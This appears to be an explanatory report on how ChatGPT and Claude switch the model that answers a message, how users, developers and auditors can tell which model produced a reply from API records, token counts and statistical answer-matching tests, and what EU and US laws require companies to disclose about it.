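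Models also get their identity wrong without such an instruction. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes mistakes such as claiming to be another model, naming the wrong developer and sending users to another product's documentation. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to provoke false identity claims, and the models mostly claimed to come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A likely cause is that training data contain a lot of text about these companies' chatbots, and some text written by the chatbots themselves.

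Even a correct answer may not identify the model that wrote an earlier reply. ChatGPT's safety routing chose a model separately for each message, so the question "Which model are you?" could go to a different model from the message before it. Suppose a user talking to GPT-4o mentions a bereavement and GPT-5 replies. If she then asks which model she is talking to and her question goes back to GPT-4o, the answer "GPT-4o" is true but doesn't tell her which model wrote the reply she was wondering about. The question may also cause a switch itself, in which case the answer would name the model it was rerouted to. One of the messages that Lex saw rerouted in September 2025 asked about the chatbot's identity.

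### Records behind the screen

When a program calls a model through an API, the company's server sends back a record along with the answer. In Anthropic's API, the record's "model" field names the model that answered. If a program asks for Fable 5 and the request falls back to Opus 4.8, the field contains Opus 4.8.

A separate marker in the answer shows where the switch happened, but Bricken and colleagues warn against relying on it. After one fallback, later messages in the conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8, and those replies have no marker because no switch happened during the reply. The usage record is more reliable, since it lists every model used for the reply and how many tokens each processed. A developer who stores only the name of the model she requested will record Opus 4.8's output as Fable 5's.

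The API gives less information about the reason for a switch. When Anthropic refuses a request outright, the response usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". In Bricken and colleagues' example of a successful fallback, the category field is empty, and the marker contains only the names of the two models. A developer may therefore learn less about the cause if Anthropic's server handles the switch than if she receives the refusal and retries the request herself.

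ChatGPT's website also receives data that it doesn't display, which users with some technical skill can read in their browser. When ChatGPT still offered GPT-3.5, members of OpenAI's forum found a field called "model_slug" in this data (*What models are my custom GPTs using?*). The field contained "gpt-4o" when GPT-4o was selected, but "text-davinci-002-render-sha" when GPT-3.5 was selected, and one member wondered whether that was a nickname for GPT-3.5. Users may therefore not be able to identify the model even from an accurate internal label.

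In September 2025, Lex found "gpt-5-chat-safety" in the same field. Two other entries showed that an "autoswitcher" was on and had selected the model. The entries Lex quoted don't include a reason for the switch.

The company that provides the model controls both kinds of record. Anthropic documents its API fields for developers and charges for a fallback answer at the rates of the model that produced it, so if the field named the wrong model, the bill could be wrong too. OpenAI could rename or remove the browser field without breaking a promise to users. The September finding was still good evidence, because the field showed a different model from the one selected in the menu, and OpenAI then confirmed that it was rerouting messages.

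Records are less trustworthy when another company resells access to a model, because the reseller can enter any model name. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked services sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found one that offered Llama 4 Maverick but apparently ran Gemma 4. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so the number of tokens on the bill can reveal the substitution.

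| Test message | Billed by the suspect service | Gemma 4 elsewhere | Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | 20 tokens | 20 | 15 |
| Its instructions | 43 tokens | 43 | 40 |
| Its name and maker | 24 tokens | 24 | 21 |

The model also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. This is some evidence of its identity, because the name contradicts the seller's claim and matches the bill. The seller replied that it was running Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. Customers could reach this service without choosing it, and on the day of the check, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick came back with Gemma 4's token counts. ChatGPT subscribers can't use this method because they pay monthly and get no bill for each message.

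### Telling models apart by their answers

Outsiders can also compare a chatbot's answers with those of a known model. This doesn't depend on the company's records, but it requires many answers from each.

Suppose model A uses a certain phrase in 30% of its answers and model B uses it in 50%. A tester collects the same number of answers from a known copy of model A and from a service that may really be running model B. He wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the models are the same, and detects the difference 80% of the time when they aren't. Statisticians call these the significance level and the power. The number of answers he needs from each source is

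n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two rates, 0.30 and 0.50, and p is their average, 0.40. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The result is

n = (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678)² / 0.04 = 3.72 / 0.04 = 93

The tester therefore needs about 93 answers from each source. Rates of 40% and 50% would require about 388, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

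Researchers get more out of each answer by comparing whole texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked for continuations of 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each, which makes 250 answers from each source. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the texts match. The distance between the sources is then

D = (average similarity within source 1) + (average similarity within source 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sources)

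If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar to each other as answers from the same source, and D is close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation many times on samples that all came from the known model.

At the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of a model, such as ones that store their weights less precisely to save money. It caught every swap to a different model except some within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. A flag means the service's answers differ from those of Meta's published weights, but the difference could come from compression or a setting rather than another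 model.

Later tests use much shorter answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares 165 models using single-token answers. With about a hundred questions per check, its test wrongly rejected the right model just under 11% of the time and wrongly accepted another model at the same rate. With the full set of questions, both rates fell to 7.3%.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a model is genuine by having it choose from short lists of letters, numbers, colours and the like. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the 250 answers with 5,000 stored answers from the genuine model. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per check.

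Parikh's method picks one model out of a list of 94. It asks for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and looks for unusual habits. Where most models answer "lavender", one may keep answering "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Each answer gives every candidate model a score:

(k + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

Here k is how often the candidate model gave that answer in earlier samples, N is the number of those samples, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. If N is 8 and V is 10, a model that produced "petrichor" six times scores 6.1/9 and one that never produced it scores 0.1/9, so this answer favours the first model by 61 to 1. The method combines the scores for all the questions and picks the model with the highest total.

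Most answers are far less distinctive than that, as the results show.

| Questions, one answer each | Exact model identified |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

### Why these tests fail for a single reply

In the phrase example, if a user initially thinks models A and B are equally likely to have written a reply, finding the phrase in it raises the probability of model B from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30), or 62.5%. If the router sends only 5% of messages to model B, the phrase raises that probability from 5% to 8%. A single ordinary reply seldom contains enough evidence to identify the model.

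Switching models message by message also makes the difference between them harder to detect. If model B writes a fifth of the replies and model A writes the rest, the phrase appears in 34% of them instead of 30%, and the tester needs about 2,130 answers from each source instead of 93. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied Gao and colleagues' test to a service that mixed answers from a model and a compressed copy of it. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the mixture about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Two distinct models would be easier to separate, because a compressed copy closely resembles the original.

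Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of the answers comes from each model. Suppose one model answers a question with the number 7 in 60% of cases, its replacement does so in 20%, and the service does so in 52%. The replacement's share is then (60 − 52) / (60 − 20), or 20%. With 250 answers to that question, the true share could plausibly be between about 5% and 35%. Miao and colleagues suggest using such estimates to check how often a service uses a fallback model it has announced, but the estimates don't show which replies came from the fallback.

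It also assumes that every message has the same chance of going to the second model, but the routing in ChatGPT and Claude depends on content. Questions like "Name a smell" aren't hard, distressing or dangerous, so they would mostly identify the model that handles easy, harmless messages. To recognise the model behind a reply about grief, a tester would have to send messages that trigger the switch and compare the replies with known answers from the destination model. OpenAI hadn't documented gpt-5-chat-safety, so outsiders had no obvious way to collect such answers. Parikh's method assigns a model it has no samples from to its nearest relative on the list.

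Answers can also change when the model stays the same. In Parikh's tests, adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and naming the model Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Parikh also cites a study in which Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected honest services 67% of the time when hidden instructions were present. ChatGPT always has standing instructions. When OpenAI rewrote those of GPT-5.2 Instant, a test based on phrases a model uses often might have wrongly indicated a new model.

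A change in how long a model thinks can also make it look like a different model. One service in Parikh's audit, sold as the reasoning model Kimi K2.5, looked like the older Kimi K2. Other services running K2.5 also looked like K2 when reasoning was off, so the seller had probably turned it off. A ChatGPT subscriber who moves GPT-6 Sol from High to Instant may likewise get answers that seem to come from another model.

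Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so one model can give two different replies to the same question, and a different answer after pressing "retry" is not evidence that the model changed. Cai and colleagues turned this randomness off and sent 100 questions both to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

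Sometimes the evidence identifies only the model family. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to identify Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026 without its maker's name. Its technical settings and the way it split text into tokens pointed to the GLM models made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu's announcement confirmed the family, but the model was the new GLM-5.3-Flash, whose internal design differed from that of the GLM models it had been matched with.

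Users could get much stronger evidence about a single reply if the company cooperated. Cai and colleagues favour running models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is using. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced total output by less than 3%, though the first word took 16% longer to appear. In a product with a router, the proof would have to accompany each reply. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) mentions another approach, in which a developer trains a model to give a set response to a secret prompt. This helps the developer recognise its own model elsewhere but doesn't help a user who doesn't know the prompt.

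### What ChatGPT and Claude users can learn today

The table shows what an ordinary user can find out in the apps and help pages in late 2026, without reading technical data.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Family name | In the menu for subscribers | In the menu |
| Exact model | The usual one for a plan and thinking level; hard to confirm for one reply | Named on the reply after a fallback |
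| Reason for a switch | In some cases, such as cybersecurity checks | Partly, from the choice of replacement |

OpenAI's help pages are the best source on exactly which model answers in ChatGPT. Subscribers can look up which model should answer, but a usage limit or a safety check could still change it. Free users can't be sure even of the model family, because OpenAI's documents conflict.

ChatGPT users have had the most trouble finding out why a switch happened. The subscriber who started the thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* learned of the safety routing from OpenAI's support staff, who explained in general terms that the system moved messages with emotional or sensitive content. The subscriber suspected a bug instead.

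Claude users can often work out the reason for a switch from the replacement model. On Opus 5.5, for example, a switch to Opus 4.8 suggests that the reason was cybersecurity. The classifier reads more than the latest message, so the user may still not know which text triggered it.

Users who need to be sure which model answered will usually do better to prevent switches than to look for them afterwards. Claude users can turn automatic switching off. ChatGPT's narrower setting for GPT-5.5 stopped automatic moves from Instant to Thinking, but OpenAI didn't present it as a way to avoid safety routing or the switch to a mini model at the usage limit.

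## What do laws require developers to test and to tell users?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American state laws on AI require companies to tell chatbot users which model wrote a reply. Laws on powerful AI mostly make developers assess individual models, while chatbot laws apply to the whole product but mainly make companies disclose that the user is talking to a machine. US consumer law may go further, because showing one model in a menu while another answers could be deceptive.

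### Models and systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can perform many different tasks, and a general-purpose AI system as one "based on a general-purpose AI model". The Act also covers companies that build a system on their own model, so OpenAI has duties both for its models and for ChatGPT as a system.

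A router is probably part of the system, since the European Commission treats the interface of an AI agent as a system component and the same reasoning should apply here. It is not a general-purpose model, because it only chooses which model answers.

The model that a chatbot switches to can be a general-purpose model with its own legal duties, even if the company never sells it separately. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own publicly available system. The exception covers only models without systemic risk that a company uses for inessential internal processes and that don't affect people's rights, so a model that answers the public doesn't qualify. OpenAI therefore could not have avoided the model rules for gpt-5-chat-safety, the undocumented model that users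 found in September 2025, just by leaving it off the model menu. It is less clear whether that model needed its own documentation or counted as a version of one OpenAI had already documented.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 appeared. Models already on the market by then, such as GPT-4o, have a different deadline for compliance. When ChatGPT moved a European user from GPT-4o to GPT-5 that September, the answers before and after the switch could therefore have come from models with different deadlines.

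### What the EU requires developers to test

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission lists these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The duties can apply to some models in a product and not to others.

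A company could meet the duty to evaluate a model without measuring how well its router works. The duty to report incidents is broader, because the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly causes a death or certain other serious harms. If ChatGPT's router failed to recognise that a man was in danger, and the original model's reply contributed to his death, the failure could count as a serious incident even if each model had passed its tests.

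The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering the router. The code, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's expected uses and available versions, and the company should consider the software around the model when it assesses the risks. A router that sent biology questions to a model without biology checks would belong in that assessment. But the code doesn't require companies to report a failure rate for the whole product, and users don't receive the full report.

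Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by evaluating models itself and fining their providers. The Act lets it request access through an API, but an API test would bypass ChatGPT's router. The Commission would have to ask for other access to find out what ChatGPT users receive.

### What the EU requires companies to tell users

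Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. One notice that ChatGPT is an AI meets this requirement whether GPT-6 Sol or a fallback model writes the reply.

Businesses that use another company's chatbot are in a similar position. Modulos, which sells software for complying with AI rules, argues that replacing GPT-4 with Claude leaves a business's duties unchanged if the system still does the same job. This makes sense for a rule about telling people they are talking to a machine, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to know whether a published test result applies to the advice she receives.

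### Frontier models in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, all regulate "frontier models" and define the term the same way. AGORA's archived text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as "a foundation model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is a general model that learns from broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

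California's definitions could support a broader reading. The law defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs. ChatGPT as a whole fits that description, so a lawyer could argue that the model is the entire product, including the router.

The rest of the law makes this reading unlikely. A frontier model has weights and a measurable amount of training, and the law refers separately to "other software" that someone may combine with it. California's law on companion chatbots uses almost the same wording to define "artificial intelligence" in general, so the legislature probably reused a stock definition without meaning to classify products as models. Illinois does not define "artificial intelligence model", so the argument is weaker there.

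When a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. A system card can serve as the report.

Changing a router's threshold doesn't modify a model, so it wouldn't normally require a new report. Training a version of a frontier model for sensitive conversations might require one. Even a lightly retrained version is above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, because the computing used for the original model counts towards it. The developer largely decides whether the version is different enough to need a report, and it must explain in its published safety framework how it decides.

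These laws cover a fallback more clearly than a router that sorts questions by difficulty. Large developers must describe how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outsiders to check that their measures work. Anthropic's biology fallback for Fable 5 is one such measure. If Anthropic claimed that flagged requests went to the weaker model when they didn't, it could be making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws forbid such statements unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A system card published in June and made outdated by a change in August would be a harder case, because it was accurate when published.

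Failing to detect a dangerous request is not necessarily a reportable incident. The definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts or losses of control that injure people, and models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the danger. If Fable 5's classifier missed a request for help with a virus and nobody was harmed, Anthropic would not have to report it under that definition.

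A developer could comply fully with these laws without testing how its chatbot responds to someone who is suicidal. The laws focus on catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### Differences between the state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that only build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). With routing, the company that chooses the model may not be the one that trained it. For example, a start-up that sells a chatbot under its own name and divides questions among GPT-6, Claude and Gemini would have no duties under the act, even though it chooses which model answers each question. The three developers would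 still have duties for their own models, though they might not know which questions the start-up sent them.

Illinois's act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin in 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

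The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not how often the product gives bad answers. But if the developer promises in its framework to send dangerous biology requests to a weaker model, the auditor can ask for evidence that it does. The auditor has much less reason to look at switching if the framework doesn't mention it.

### California's law on companion chatbots

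The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as "an artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface" that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot's platform available in California. Because the law applies to the service people use, adding a router or changing the model behind the chatbot doesn't affect those duties.

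ChatGPT may well be a companion chatbot under this definition, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and people use ChatGPT for far more. The definition also depends on what the chatbot can do rather than what the company intended, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that at least some people found ChatGPT capable of sustaining a relationship. Before the bill became law, Crowell & Moring warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the definition might cover ordinary virtual assistants.

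An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and must publish details of it. An operator whose protocol relies on safety routing may have to disclose that the routing exists. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a company to describe its router to the public. A company could still publish one page about the routing without marking the replies it affects.

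From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but the law doesn't require them to measure how many people in danger the protocol misses. A count of 50,000 referrals could mean that a chatbot found nearly everyone who needed one, or that it missed half of them and issued thousands to people who didn't need one. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

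The operator must state that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. It must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI and, by default, give them a reminder at least every three hours. None of these notices has to name a model. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's and Illinois' frontier laws give individuals no such right.

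### Could an unannounced switch be deceptive?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

Suppose a Plus subscriber chose GPT-4o in late September 2025 and asked for help writing a eulogy for her father. The safety routing sent her message to GPT-5, but the menu still showed GPT-4o.

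She could argue that the model name in the menu was a specific claim about which model she was using, and that it was false for that reply. The FTC generally presumes that express claims are material. Access to GPT-4o was also part of the subscription, since OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users.

OpenAI could point to its September announcement of the routing. It could also say that the menu shows a starting model, that reasonable customers expect safety features to override their settings, and that hardly anyone would cancel a subscription because another model wrote one reply.

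The announcement is a weak defence, because a company usually can't correct a misleading label with a statement that most customers never see. The argument about materiality is stronger, but it depends on how often the switches happened, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

In the forum post *OpenAI is quietly pushing GPT‑5 instead of GPT‑4o*, one subscriber reported choosing GPT-4o and getting GPT-5 more than 90% of the time. That is far more than a filter for emotional messages should produce, so the cause may have been a fault or an unusual set of conversations. The post also weakens the claim of deception, because the subscriber noticed that GPT-5 was "even listed under the answers". Users can learn about the switch from a label on the reply, but only after it has happened and only if they look.

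Terms of service might help OpenAI defend against a breach of contract claim, because they commonly let a company change its features. A subscriber who accepted such terms may have no right to a particular model. But a general right to change the service doesn't make a specific label true, and the FTC doesn't accept that fine print can correct a misleading claim.

The argument is much weaker for other kinds of switching. Someone who chose "Auto" knew that the software would select a model, and Claude users get a notice after a fallback. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 was more questionable, even though the label was arguably correct. A researcher paying for the company's best public model would have wanted to know that some answers would be deliberately weakened, but the only warning was in a long system card.

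Section 5 also covers test results in advertising. When a company publishes a figure for "GPT-5" that it measured on gpt-5-thinking, a customer who mostly gets answers from gpt-5-main could say the figure misled her. The company could point to the system card, which names the model tested, but the customer may have seen only the launch post.

### Complaints and lawsuits

No one seems to have sued over model switching itself, though regulators may have received complaints that they haven't made public. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) describes complaints on Reddit, some from users who said that ChatGPT switched models when a topic became emotional or legally complex. The people who complained could not have sued under section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. They would have had to sue under a state consumer law or their contract.

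State officials can also bring consumer cases. *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* (Levine, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while misleading consumers. The accusations Levine summarizes concern dangerous advice and the collection of children's data, not the choice of model. Still, a court deciding whether "ChatGPT" was safe may need to establish which model wrote the answers in question, and OpenAI's internal records could then matter more than the system cards.

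The table shows what each law applies to and whether it requires the company to name the answering model.

| Law | Unit of duty | Duty to name the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | General-purpose AI model | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI system | No, only to disclose that it is AI |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | No |
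| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | No |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot and its platform | No, only to disclose in some cases that it is AI |
| FTC Act, section 5 | A company's claims and practices | No general duty, but a misleading label may be illegal |
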